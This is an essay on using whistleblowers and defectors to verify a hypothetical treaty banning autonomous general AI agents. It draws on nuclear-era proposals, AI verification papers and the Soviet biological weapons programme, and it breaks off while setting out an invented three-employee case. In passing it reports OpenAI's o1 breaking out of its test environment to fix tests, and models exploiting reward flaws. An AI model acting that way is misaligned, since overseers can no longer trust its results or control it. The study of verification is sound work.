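# Whistleblowers, defectors and societal verification in detecting covert AI agent work

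## What societal verification is and what it would have to detect

Societal verification means checking compliance with an agreement through reports from citizens and employees, alongside official inspections. The idea came from nuclear disarmament, whose advocates wanted treaties to enlist anyone who might know of a hidden bomb. Researchers who study how governments could enforce limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it, because satellites and power meters could miss much of the forbidden AI work.

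The two kinds of insider that matter most are whistleblowers and defectors. A whistleblower deliberately reports a violation to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A defector leaves the country and tells a foreign government what they know. Their reports would go, directly or through a government, to a verification body, the national or international organisation that checks compliance.

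The agreement would let developers build AI tools but not autonomous general agents. An AI tool does a bounded task when asked, such as translating a contract or marking a tumour on a scan, and pursues no goals of its own between requests. An autonomous general agent plans and carries out long tasks across many domains with little human direction. Developers turn a tool into something closer to an agent largely through agent training, which rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks by acting through software or other tools. A covert project, meaning work that breaks the agreement and is hidden from the verification body, might therefore consist of one forbidden kind of training among several legal ones.

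### Why the work leaves few traces

Nuclear weapons were an easier target for societal verification than AI research is. The physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, argued that hiding an arsenal takes complex facilities and many people with specialised skills. AI research also needs skilled people, but much less physical infrastructure. Aaron Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research takes relatively few chips. He relies on a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which estimated the computing used to develop the algorithmic innovations behind two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3. About half of the innovations took less than the equivalent of eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Scher knows of no method that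 could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

A cluster of eight H100s would also fall below the limits treaty drafters have proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than sixteen H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would cost about $250,000. The same draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the calculations in a run). In Barnett's other measure, eight H100s correspond to about 10²¹ FLOP in total, a tenth of that threshold.

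Barnett counted innovations, though, not finished systems. Practitioners report that many ideas that work well in small experiments scale poorly, and Scher cites work showing that the value of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. Building a working frontier agent takes more chips than developing an idea for one, which makes the builder easier to find. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were also not the kind of agent that would be banned, so the figure is at best a rough guide to what training such an agent would take. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. If that continues, a hidden cluster that is too small now could be large enough in two or three years.

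Even when inspectors find a cluster, they learn little from it. Agents are trained on the same chips as translation tools. The two kinds of training are hard to tell apart even with access to the code, but the people who set up the training know which kind it was.

### What earlier proposals asked of citizens

The physicist Leo Szilard set out a role for civil society in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a workshop at Princeton University. Rotblat dates the idea later, crediting Lewis Bohn, who wrote a memorandum on it for the RAND Corporation, and Seymour Melman, who edited *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). Melman's book included a chapter by W. M. Evan called "Inspection by the People", whose title suggests that ordinary people should do some of the inspecting.

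In *World Peace Through World Law*, the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a revised United Nations Charter that would require, rather than request, anyone with information about a violation to report it at once to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewards and for asylum, which would extend to the informant's family, and no nation could penalise an informant. Bohn wanted governments to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the inspectors, and wanted a government's failure to publicise that law to count as a major breach in itself. In 1961, Szilard suggested that the accused government pay the informant a tax-free million dollars.

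In 1958 the American Institute of Public Opinion and its foreign affiliates polled the public in six countries about reporting secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Clear majorities in all six favoured a duty to report them, and at least half of those interviewed said they would do so. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84 per cent against 69 per cent for everybody else. Rotblat took this as grounds for confidence that people would report, but the evidence is weak because scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples, all six countries were democracies, and respondents risked nothing by saying they would report.

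Rotblat gave the idea its present name in 1992. He thought that instruments and inspections could police a treaty that cut arsenals to a few per cent of their size, but not one that cut them to zero, where a handful of hidden bombs would give a cheat great power. He wanted citizens to fill that gap, and wanted the treaty to oblige each state to write the right and duty of reporting into national law, so that telling an international body about one's own government would no longer be treason. He asked more of scientists, whose organisations would keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing, along with unexplained recruitment and bulk purchases of equipment. The scheme depended on what he called a loyalty to mankind, above loyalty to the nation. He doubted the value of rewards and wanted the authority to disregard anonymous reports, to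 keep out hoaxes, whereas the AI proposals favour both rewards and anonymous reporting.

He also answered the objection that nobody would dare to report under a dictatorship. A state that signed would have to accept monitoring offices on its soil, he said, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. This assumes that the dictator signs in earnest or can't risk refusing. Governments have shown little enthusiasm for the scheme. The negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause" that would have required societal verification and protected those who took part.

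Later writers asked less of the individual. The German jurist Dieter Deiseroth, according to the AbeBooks description of his book, used the term for any involvement of civil society in monitoring how a state carries out its treaties, and counted journalists, universities and think tanks among those who report. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) moved further from Rotblat. Its working group had in mind states and international organisations using what the public already produces, such as social media posts and experts' readings of commercial satellite images. Most citizens would only have to keep posting, though states might also ask some of them to gather new data. The group ruled out "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies".

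That version suits a reactor or a missile site, which people can photograph, but it is of little use for detecting eight chips in an office. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues rate satellite images and open-source information only as supplements, and Scher expects public sources to work mainly against rule-breakers who don't hide.

### How the AI proposals use insiders

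To detect hidden work, the AI literature has returned to the older idea of relying on people who know about it to report it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compiled ten methods for detecting two violations, an unauthorised training run and an unauthorised data centre. They classed whistleblowers, along with satellites and customs data, as "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods that a state can use without the suspect's consent. Their potential whistleblowers are employees, contractors and local residents who notice something suspicious. They expected a violator to respond by keeping the work secret and the organisation small, and said it might physically or digitally block staff from contacting the verification body. They suggested regular in-person conversations with employees to counter such blocking.

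But inspectors can't hold regular conversations with a suspect's employees unless the suspect lets them in, so the remedy requires the consent that the category was supposed to do without. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, acknowledge that although a state can run a whistleblower programme against an unwilling rival, important practices for making it effective rely on the rival's cooperation.

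Baker and colleagues' design has six layers, and they expect that any one of them, if fully built, could verify compliance alone. Three monitor the hardware, through security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Under the whistleblower programme, employees would confidentially see some of what their employer has declared to the verifiers, so that anyone who knows a declaration is false can report it. Staff could also expose tampering with the hardware layers, since a state would need engineers to alter its chips and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues think the staff layers could start at short notice, whereas the hardware layers still need substantial research. But they call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, because it depends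 on the number and loyalty of accomplices. The design is meant to oversee uses of thousands of chips over several months, which may be too narrow a scope for detecting a hidden agent project.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and ban research that advances general AI or weakens verification. The draft devotes an article to whistleblowers, who would help locate undeclared chips and check compliance with the research ban.

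Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify the research ban. Eight are for covert projects, and he ranks whistleblowers first among these, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants. The ranking reflects his informal weighing of costs and benefits; nobody has tried the methods against a hidden AI project. For declared organisations, he prefers automated code review. He also lists a measure in which five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that no banned research is under way, which he considers cheap but useless against a highly competent adversary.

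These proposals set their limits mainly by size rather than by whether an AI is a tool or an agent. Wasil and colleagues look for training runs and buildings above an agreed size, and Scher and colleagues also cap size. A size cap is a poor way to enforce a tools-only rule, because a very large run might produce a tool for reading scans while a modest run could train an agent and stay under the cap. The closest Scher and colleagues' treaty comes to separating tools from agents is an exemption for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only at driving, so it isn't a general agent. Scher and colleagues also cite Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which, according to its subtitle, argues for closing the gates to artificial general intelligence and discusses what to build instead.

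Two of the frameworks could accommodate a tools-only rule with little change. Scher leaves open which research a treaty would forbid, so negotiators could include agent research. Baker and colleagues want to establish which models, data and code a developer used, so that inspectors can run whatever test the agreement names. Somebody would still have to devise a test that separates a tool from an agent, and Scher warns that nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a model can do. An insider would therefore have a harder job under this rule than under a size cap, because they would have to know what the training was for, not just that a large cluster exists.

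### Three violators and the people around them

Scher considers three kinds of violator. He expects a legal ban to reduce all three, and speculates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. We can infer who would know about the research that continued from the work each violator would have to do.

Scher describes a covert state project as highly competent at security, and says it may have secret data centres and be wholly unknown to the verification body. Such a project would probably have the widest circle of people around it, including researchers, the officials who fund them, guards, building and maintenance crews, chip suppliers and neighbours. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a data centre underground involves even more people. Yet most of them would know very little, because a competent state would compartmentalise the work,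 so that each person learns only what their own task requires. An electrician could report that the site exists, which would be enough to expose a breach if an agreement obliges states to declare their chips. Under a tools-only rule without that obligation, the verification body would need information from one of the researchers or someone who supervised them.

The verification body at least knows where to find an established company. Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, which he describes as generally law-abiding and highly competent at AI development. Building a large model typically takes hundreds of people, many of whom understand the work they see. The likely violation is agent training hidden inside a legal tool programme. The informed insiders, meaning those who have seen enough to recognise and describe a violation, would be the engineers who design the training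 tasks and rewards, the staff who test the resulting model, and the managers who assign the work. Product staff and data centre operators might notice only that a project used more computing than its stated purpose explained. If the government is complicit in the violation, the company's staff face the same dangers as the staff of a state project, though the company's location is still public.

Rogue academics and poorly funded groups have almost no insiders. Scher thinks they would progress slowly or through some new approach to AI, if at all, but eight chips might be enough for them to try an idea. The people who knew would be a few collaborators, perhaps a student, a university's system administrator, and whoever rented them the chips. Collaborators are unlikely to report the work because they share the group's convictions. A researcher who turned down an invitation to join is more likely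 to report it, as is an administrator who wonders about the workload. Such a group may also expose itself, since people who break a rule on principle sometimes publish their results, as Scher notes.

Automation would shrink all three circles. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research and argues that, once they are good enough at it, a violator would need chips but not human experts. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain: organisational leaders, the crews who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee AI systems in use. Of these, the maintenance crews are the least likely to know whether the model in their building is a tool or an agent.

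## What defectors revealed about the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the main precedent for judging what insiders can reveal about a hidden project. It employed tens of thousands of people, many times more than a hidden AI project would need, yet about fifteen years passed before one of them described it in detail to a foreign government. The programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in 1972, took effect in 1975 and bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet government helped to draft the treaty, ratified it and declared that it had no such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, so nobody could check this declaration.

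### Biopreparat and its cover stories

In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev secretly ordered a programme to modernise the country's biological weapons, partly by engineering germs that antibiotics and vaccines could not stop. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1973 or 1974 (accounts differ) and presented as a civilian maker of medicines. The fullest inside account comes from Ken Alibek, its second-in-command from 1988. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), puts Biopreparat's staff in the late 1980s at some 30,000 of the more than 60,000 people in the whole programme. Most of the others worked for the armed forces or various ministries. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), by the journalist Mark Urban, gives a lower figure of 25,000 for the agency. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who helped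 to inspect the sites, places Biopreparat at the edge of the programme, supplying expertise and a respectable front for work whose core was military.

The civilian cover was plausible because bacteria grow the same way whether they are meant for a vaccine or a weapon. A weapons plant could pass as a pesticide factory, much as a developer might pass off agent training as work on a tool. Omutninsk, a compound in western Russia where more than ten thousand people lived and worked, officially made agricultural chemicals. Its gate guards wore no uniforms, and its staff used a post office box number in coded messages. Alibek, an army colonel, carried one identity document showing his rank and another identifying him as a civilian.

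Biopreparat used different cover stories for different audiences. It told local people and ordinary staff that an institute did civilian research, which was partly true. It told staff with some clearance that the secret work was for defence against a biological attack. Only one other group officially knew that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, that group was 30 of the 4,200 staff.

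Even senior people knew different things about the programme. When Alibek arrived at Omutninsk in 1975, a KGB officer told him in a five-minute conversation that a treaty banned biological weapons, and that the Americans had signed it and were believed to be lying. Alibek writes that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, told Urban that nobody explained to him directly why it existed. He worked out its purpose from top-secret documents he received, and learned that the work broke a treaty only after he had left the country. In his last years there, he could therefore have reported a weapons programme without knowing that it violated a treaty.

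Some people outside the inner group guessed that the programme existed. The Foreign Ministry had to answer American complaints without officially knowing about it, and one of its department heads told Alibek he didn't believe him. Such a suspicion would have given a foreign government little to act on. By 1988 Biopreparat had also prepared for foreign inspectors, with a manual of scripted answers for staff to memorise in case they were asked what a room or a machine was for. A task force with the equivalent of $400,000 drew up blueprints for a fictional biodefence plant to explain why the laboratories needed such strict containment.

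### Three scientists who left

Pasechnik was the first to defect. He had accepted the directorship of his institute in 1975, and it began work in earnest in 1980. It studied how to turn germs into usable weapons, for example by milling them into fine powder or spraying them from cruise missiles. Because it stood in the middle of a city, it used harmless vaccine strains. He therefore knew about processing and delivery first-hand, but he also knew what several other institutes did and what Biopreparat's governing council had ordered, including intensive work on plague from 1985.

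In October 1989 Alibek gave Pasechnik permission to visit a company in France. On the morning of his return flight, Pasechnik said farewell to the colleague travelling with him and stayed behind, while his wife waited at the airport in Moscow. Urban says he defected on a business trip to Britain, but Alibek's account is more detailed, and Alibek had approved the trip. Pasechnik told Urban that he left out of disgust and a wish to help stop the programme. Alibek remembered that Pasechnik, then 51, worried about compulsory retirement at 55 and doubted that he had achieved what he wanted. These accounts of his motives may both be true.

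His evidence was not a complete surprise. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 had already alarmed Western governments, and Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an impressive catalogue of intelligence pointing to an illegal programme. But they lacked a source credible enough on its nature and scale to hold the attention of presidents and prime ministers. Frank Malinoski, an American army researcher who joined the first visits to Soviet sites, also told the American television series Frontline that intelligence agencies had long suspected a programme and that the defector added substance.

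Alibek left in the autumn of 1992, several months after resigning. When a KGB captain telephoned the day before his departure, Alibek said he was taking a short holiday in Kazakhstan. He flew there with his family, returned to Moscow late at night, and boarded a flight out of the country the next morning. For most of the following year he answered questions nearly every weekday in an office in Virginia. He could describe the whole of Biopreparat, whereas Pasechnik had known one institute well and others in part. He had also run the preparations for foreign inspectors, so he knew how the agency had planned to deceive them. His questioners mostly wanted to know which stocks and factories remained, and he complained that they showed little interest in what the weapons could do.

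Sergei Popov, a biochemist, had the lowest rank of the three. He was a division head at Vector from 1976 to 1986 and then at Obolensk, an institute south of Moscow that worked on bacteria, according to a biographical note that the blogger jbmoore61 (2008) reposted with an interview from 2000. He defected to Britain in 1992. His two institutes did the genetic engineering that made the programme unusual, such as combining genes from different viruses or giving a bacterium genes that would disturb the victim's nervous system. Someone in his position could describe laboratory experiments but would have known much less than Alibek about budgets, stockpiles or orders from above.

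Popov and Alibek defected to different countries, so their early accounts are reasonably independent checks on each other. Their later statements are less independent, because Alibek told the American television series NOVA that Popov was by then his friend and co-worker.

### From a secret complaint to failed inspections

Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information privately at first. In May 1990 their ambassadors told Anatoly Chernyaev, foreign policy adviser to the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, that they had new evidence of a violation. Chernyaev answered that perhaps the information was wrong, perhaps Gorbachev knew of a programme and had kept it from him, or perhaps neither of them knew. George Bush and Margaret Thatcher then challenged Gorbachev. He denied the violation, but later in 1990 he invited a joint team to see Biopreparat sites.

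The two sides spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the hosts time to clean up. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well and had supplied recent details. At Obolensk the hosts kept the team out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, claiming quarantine rules. At Vector, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, officials said that chambers for testing aerosols and explosions were for agricultural projects, and that sealed milling machines ground salt.

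Alibek and Handelman say that a few weeks after the defection, Soviet officials agreed to destroy everything at that institute connected with secret work. More than a year later, the visitors still found test chambers there and signs of work on plague. Either the order was not carried out or the managers thought a cover story would be enough. The team knew from a defector's description which machines to ask about.

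A Soviet delegation made return visits to the United States in December 1991. It saw derelict production and filling equipment from the American programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969, and claimed that this was a mothballed capability. The Soviet Union dissolved days later. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted the offensive programme, and in April he banned it by decree. Russia also sent the United Nations a declaration naming the research sites, including Leningrad, Obolensk and Vector's site.

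The admission left open whether the work had stopped. In August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and his American counterpart, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the programme seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban, who obtained the letter, reports that it described work towards industrial production of a plague strain resistant to sixteen antibiotics. Pasechnik had said that the experiments to make resistant plague were unfinished when he left in 1989, so the new claim must have come from someone with later access. Kelly confirms that further information from defectors prompted the protest.

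In September 1992 the three governments signed what became known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected. It also promised information on how it had dismantled the programme. Working groups were to arrange visits, exchanges of accounts of past programmes, and help with converting weapons sites to civilian use. Only the visits to non-military sites took place, mainly because the parties became absorbed in arguing about access to military ones.

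The agreement was first put into practice in November 1992, with a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's institute. The American and British observers asked the questions, while the Russian inquirers looked on and then reported that nothing improper was happening. Visits to four more sites followed in October 1993 and January 1994. Two of these sites adjoined other suspect organisations, and Russia used the sites' legal boundaries to keep the visitors out of the neighbouring organisations unless they gave up one of their other visits. Even so, at three of the sites the visitors found signs that weapons work had taken place there after 1975, such as production halls hardened against attack and space for munitions-filling lines.

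Russia insisted on visits in return, and its inspectors went to two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Officials held technical meetings in London and Moscow in 1994 to try to settle rules for further visits, but Russia's account of its past programme fell well short of what Britain and the United States expected. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the Americans never answered. Kelly counts the industry's anger at the visits among the reasons the United States rejected a verification protocol for the whole treaty in 2001.

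### Which claims held up

Kelly, who took part in all of these visits, concluded that they confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered and justified confidence in what he said about others. Kelly was not a neutral judge, and the teams' reports were still classified when he wrote. The sites visited in 1991 were also the ones Pasechnik knew best, so those visits tested the strongest part of his testimony. But Yeltsin's admission and Russia's declaration to the United Nations support the same conclusion, even though the Russian government had good reason to play the matter down. Kelly concedes that the visits found no single piece of conclusive proof. They found equipment and containment that made little sense for the stated purpose, and the defectors' evidence explained why they were there.

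Alibek's record is more mixed. Kelly found his information of considerable value, and he was well placed to know Biopreparat's structure, its projects and its methods of deception. But several of his best-known claims are about matters further from his own work. He writes that in 1988 a general asked him to calculate how long it would take to prepare anthrax for SS-18 missiles, which could reach American cities. The evidence is one meeting with three colonels he had never met before and never saw again. American intelligence agencies did not believe that such a weapon existed, and the claim was missing from his debriefings. Alibek told Frontline that the Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat, stored the weapons, so delivery was largely outside his field.

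Alibek also feared that Vector was combining smallpox with Ebola. As deputy head he had approved a project to splice genes from another virus into smallpox. In 1997 Vector's scientists reported that they had put an Ebola gene into vaccinia, a related and far milder virus, and described this as a step towards a vaccine. Alibek took it as proof that they were following the old weapons plan. Alibek and Handelman acknowledge that he could not know whether a combined weapon existed, and that Peter Jahrling, an American army scientist who had attended some of his debriefings, called the idea "sheer fantasy". The published work is consistent with both Alibek's reading and the vaccine explanation.

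Other claims were hearsay or guesswork. An officer told Alibek that Soviet aircraft had attacked Afghan guerrillas with glanders, a disease mainly of horses, but Alibek had no documents to support the story. Years after leaving office, he declared that Iraq undoubtedly had weapons of mass destruction, but searches after the 2003 invasion found no biological weapons there. His memoir also dates the ambassadors' complaint to the end of 1989, several months too early. By the time he made the later claims, he was earning his living in biodefence, which gave him an interest in the threat being large. These problems do not discredit his account of the agency he helped to run, but anyone using his testimony has to separate what he managed from what others told him and what he inferred from journals.

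### How long it took, and who talked

The first detailed report came fifteen or sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded. Part of this delay was the time the programme took to grow, since Pasechnik's institute had been working in earnest for only nine years when he left. A similar delay would make human sources almost useless against a hidden AI project, because the amount of computing such a project needs is falling so quickly.

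All three named defectors were managers. Technicians, guards and fermenter operators were far more numerous, but none became a known source of comparable importance. Three defectors among 30,000 employees is one in ten thousand, and at that rate a covert AI project with 300 staff would have about a 3 per cent chance of producing even one. But most of the 30,000 had little to tell. If the proportion of staff with the highest clearance at Vector held across Biopreparat, only about 200 people officially knew the programme's purpose, and three defectors would be more than one in a hundred of those. This estimate is rough, because Vector may be unrepresentative and others learned the truth unofficially. It suggests that a project in which most staff understand the work, as at an AI company, would be considerably more likely to produce a defector than its headcount implies.

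None of the three could say what went on in the closed military laboratories after 1992, and Western inspectors never got in. Their testimony also could not establish when or against whom the Soviet leadership would have used the weapons. Alibek heard American cities mentioned in planning meetings, but the colonels who would have chosen the targets did not discuss the choice with him. In 2002 Kelly still found experts divided over whether Russia's programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

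### Whether it depended on the Soviet Union opening up

Two of the three defectors left after the Soviet state had collapsed, when its exit controls had weakened. The KGB was watching Alibek but failed to stop him from flying out of Moscow's main international airport with his wife and children. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) recounts that in the same period the chemist Vil Mirzayanov went public inside Russia about new chemical weapons, co-writing an article in *Moscow News* in September 1992. These cases are weak evidence of what insiders would do under a government in full control.

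Pasechnik's case is harder to dismiss because he left a month before the Berlin Wall fell, while the Soviet Union was intact and the KGB closely watched scientists with secrets. Alibek writes that nobody had defected from Biopreparat before. But Pasechnik had never been allowed abroad until the trip on which he escaped, which the agency approved because it wanted to buy equipment from a French company. He had been unhappy for some time, so the chance to travel probably decided when he left, not whether he wanted to. A state that kept such scientists at home would have depended much less on their silence.

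The Soviet political opening mattered more for what happened after Pasechnik talked. Kelly thinks the investigation would have been inconceivable in earlier times. American governments had complained repeatedly about the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Soviet diplomats had replied that the complaints were damaging the treaty and relations between the two countries. Gorbachev, who wanted agreements with the West, let the inspectors in. But London and Washington wanted him, and later Yeltsin, to survive politically, which limited how hard they pushed. Pasechnik's report might have produced only another denial in a more closed country, but it might have led to more pressure for access to the military laboratories if the West had been less anxious to protect the country's leaders.

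## Defining a violation that an employee can recognise

Vladimir Pasechnik knew that he was helping to make weapons, but not that a treaty banned them. An employee of an AI company would probably know about a rule against autonomous general agents, because their employer would have had to change its plans to comply, but they might not know whether their own work broke it. Building a good coding assistant now takes much the same work as building an agent. An engineer could therefore spend a year on a forbidden project believing it was legal, and a colleague on a legal project could report it as a violation in good faith.

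### Why the line between tool and agent is hard to see

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people build advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result itself. On this view, a programmer could easily tell the two apart by checking whether the software carries out the action it has chosen.

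The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would turn tools into agents, because a person who must approve every action slows a system down. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed. He also thought that agents would be more intelligent, since they can choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem. The claim about intelligence is open to dispute, because language models still learn a great deal by predicting text. The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained the model *GLM-5* (2026) on 28.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before they began reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of what it does.

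The commercial argument has held up better. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes how coding models have moved from completing a programmer's code to searching a software project, editing its files, running tests and repairing their own mistakes. A company can build an agent this way without anyone deciding to, because each step makes the coding product more useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whatever its engineers want. Their evidence there is a few incidents, such as OpenAI's model o1 breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If they are right, a developer could break a tools-only rule by accident.

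Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system (its "affordances"), and goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so a rule could in principle work by restricting just one. But a small change in training can create a goal. In their example, a program that sorts items into classes has no goal if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if its designers give one class twice the weight of another. They also hold that a model trained only to predict text has no goals, but that later training to follow instructions and satisfy raters typically gives it some. A rule against any goal-directedness would therefore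 ban ordinary chatbots.

Their alternative to agents is a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely an answer is to be true and do nothing else. Such a system would clearly count as a tool. Yet they warn that a user could turn it into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. The violation would then lie in the outside program, and the staff who trained the model might know nothing about it.

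### How developers train a coding assistant and an agent

Kuaishou's model is a useful example because its developers describe it as focused on coding, so they might declare it as a tool under a tools-only rule. They took changes that programmers had made to real software projects, along with the tests for those changes, and rewrote each change as a self-contained task. An automated system then rebuilt each project inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where the model could attempt the tasks, and checked that the project's tests ran properly. This produced more than 100,000 environments in twelve programming languages.

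During reinforcement learning, the model received the full reward for a task only if the faulty code passed its tests and everything that had worked before still worked. It lost points for bad habits, such as calling the same tool repeatedly, and earned some credit for partial progress when it failed.

The team used much the same approach for general tool use. From real business tasks, it generated simulated services and millions of new tasks with results that a program could check, and kept more than 100,000 of those tasks. They include writing and data analysis as well as coding. The model's attempts average 15 tool calls, and the longest run to more than 100 steps. Finally, the team trained five specialist models, for software engineering, tool use, command-line work, web coding and general knowledge, and taught a single model to imitate all five.

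Other developers also combine the two kinds of training. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), one stage of reinforcement learning covers coding, search and the use of simulated services from more than 150 domains. GLM-5's developers trained it in reasoning, then agentic skills, then general skills, and tested it by having it run a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. The training tasks in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) range from coding and search to machine learning experiments and scientific software. Sage's developers generate long tasks by linking tools from different environments until each task reaches a target number of tool calls, so an engineer could make the training more agent-like by raising that target. Laboratories that publish less about their methods may organise the work differently.

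These reports do not describe who did which job, but someone who can build a sandbox and tests for a software bug can build them for an expense claim. The software can also unintentionally hide from staff whether they are training a coding assistant or a general agent. At Kuaishou, a gateway program connects the training system to the environments, so that engineers can plug in any environment without exposing its inner workings to the training system. The text of each attempt still passes through, but an engineer who maintained only the training system could do their job without reading it, and might see the rewards rise without knowing whether the model was repairing code or planning a marketing campaign. The difference is clearest in the list of tasks, which many of the staff would have no reason to open.

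### Five candidate definitions

A rule should define a violation by something people can observe, because a developer can easily deny its intentions. People could honestly disagree about each of the five obvious candidates.

The people who build and test the training tasks would know how long they are, because they set or measure the length. But a developer could fairly ask what counts as one task. In long sessions, the software that connects a model to its tools often compresses the history or hands part of the work to a second copy of the model. The KwaiKAT Team notes that one session can then produce several training samples, so a developer's records might show only short tasks when the model had done a long one. A limit on length would also wrongly cover an assistant that makes the same routine correction in a thousand files, and would not cover a trading agent that makes each decision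 in a fraction of a second.

**Freedom to act through tools.** Security and sandbox engineers know whether a model can reach the internet, an email account or a payment system. But a model may train entirely on simulated services, so its developer could truthfully say that it had never sent an email or spent any money, even if it had practised both thousands of times. A rule against such access would also catch a search assistant, or a program that books a meeting when asked. There is also no obvious point at which a model has no freedom to act, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, even a model in a sandbox can affect the world through the people who talk to it.

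**Breadth of domains** comes closest to what makes an agent general, and a limit on it would spare self-driving cars. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limited abilities make a loss of control unlikely enough. But few employees see the full range of a model's training. Someone who builds accounting tasks sees only those, while the managers who choose the mix and the engineers who merge the specialist models see all of it. A developer could also argue that coding is a single domain, although code can book flights, trade shares or train another AI. On its own, a limit on breadth would also catch a chatbot that only answers questions, if it does so on every subject.

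A violation could be defined as **rewarding a model for finishing multi-step tasks**, which is what agent training means. The engineers who code the reward can see it, and the people who rate the model's attempts can see at least part of it. But this definition would also cover Kuaishou's coding model and any assistant like it. A developer that used no reward, and instead trained a model to imitate an existing agent's successful attempts, could dispute whether the definition applies, though Gwern considers imitation a form of reinforcement learning. Even staff who can read the reward may not know what it teaches. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that the reward function is often the part that reviewers still cannot audit, and that models commonly learn to exploit its flaws.

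**Deployment without human approval** would be the easiest violation for ordinary people to report, because product staff and customers could see it. However, it happens only after the developer has trained the agent, and a covert project might never have a customer. Developers and critics could also disagree about what counts as approval, since a product may ask for a click before each action while its users approve everything without reading it. Gwern saw signs of this in the American drone programme, where he thought operational pressure was slowly turning human controllers into rubber stamps. A rule against deployment without approval would also ban spam filters, which delete messages without asking anyone.

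A workable rule would probably combine several of these features. It might forbid developers to reward a model for long tasks that need tools from several unrelated fields, unless the system is confined to one application. That would exempt chatbots, spam filters, self-driving cars and arguably a coding assistant trained only for coding. But to recognise a violation, an employee would have to know how long the tasks were, which tools and fields they involved, and what the developer rewarded. Making the definition of an agent more accurate therefore reduces the number of employees who can apply it.

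### Three employees on one project

Suppose a company declares a coding assistant under this combined rule. Its managers want a general agent, so they then add tasks in accounting, travel booking and machine learning research. Its staff include a builder of training environments, a data contractor and a cluster engineer, none of whom knows the managers' plan. The work in this invented case resembles what Kuaishou's developers describe.

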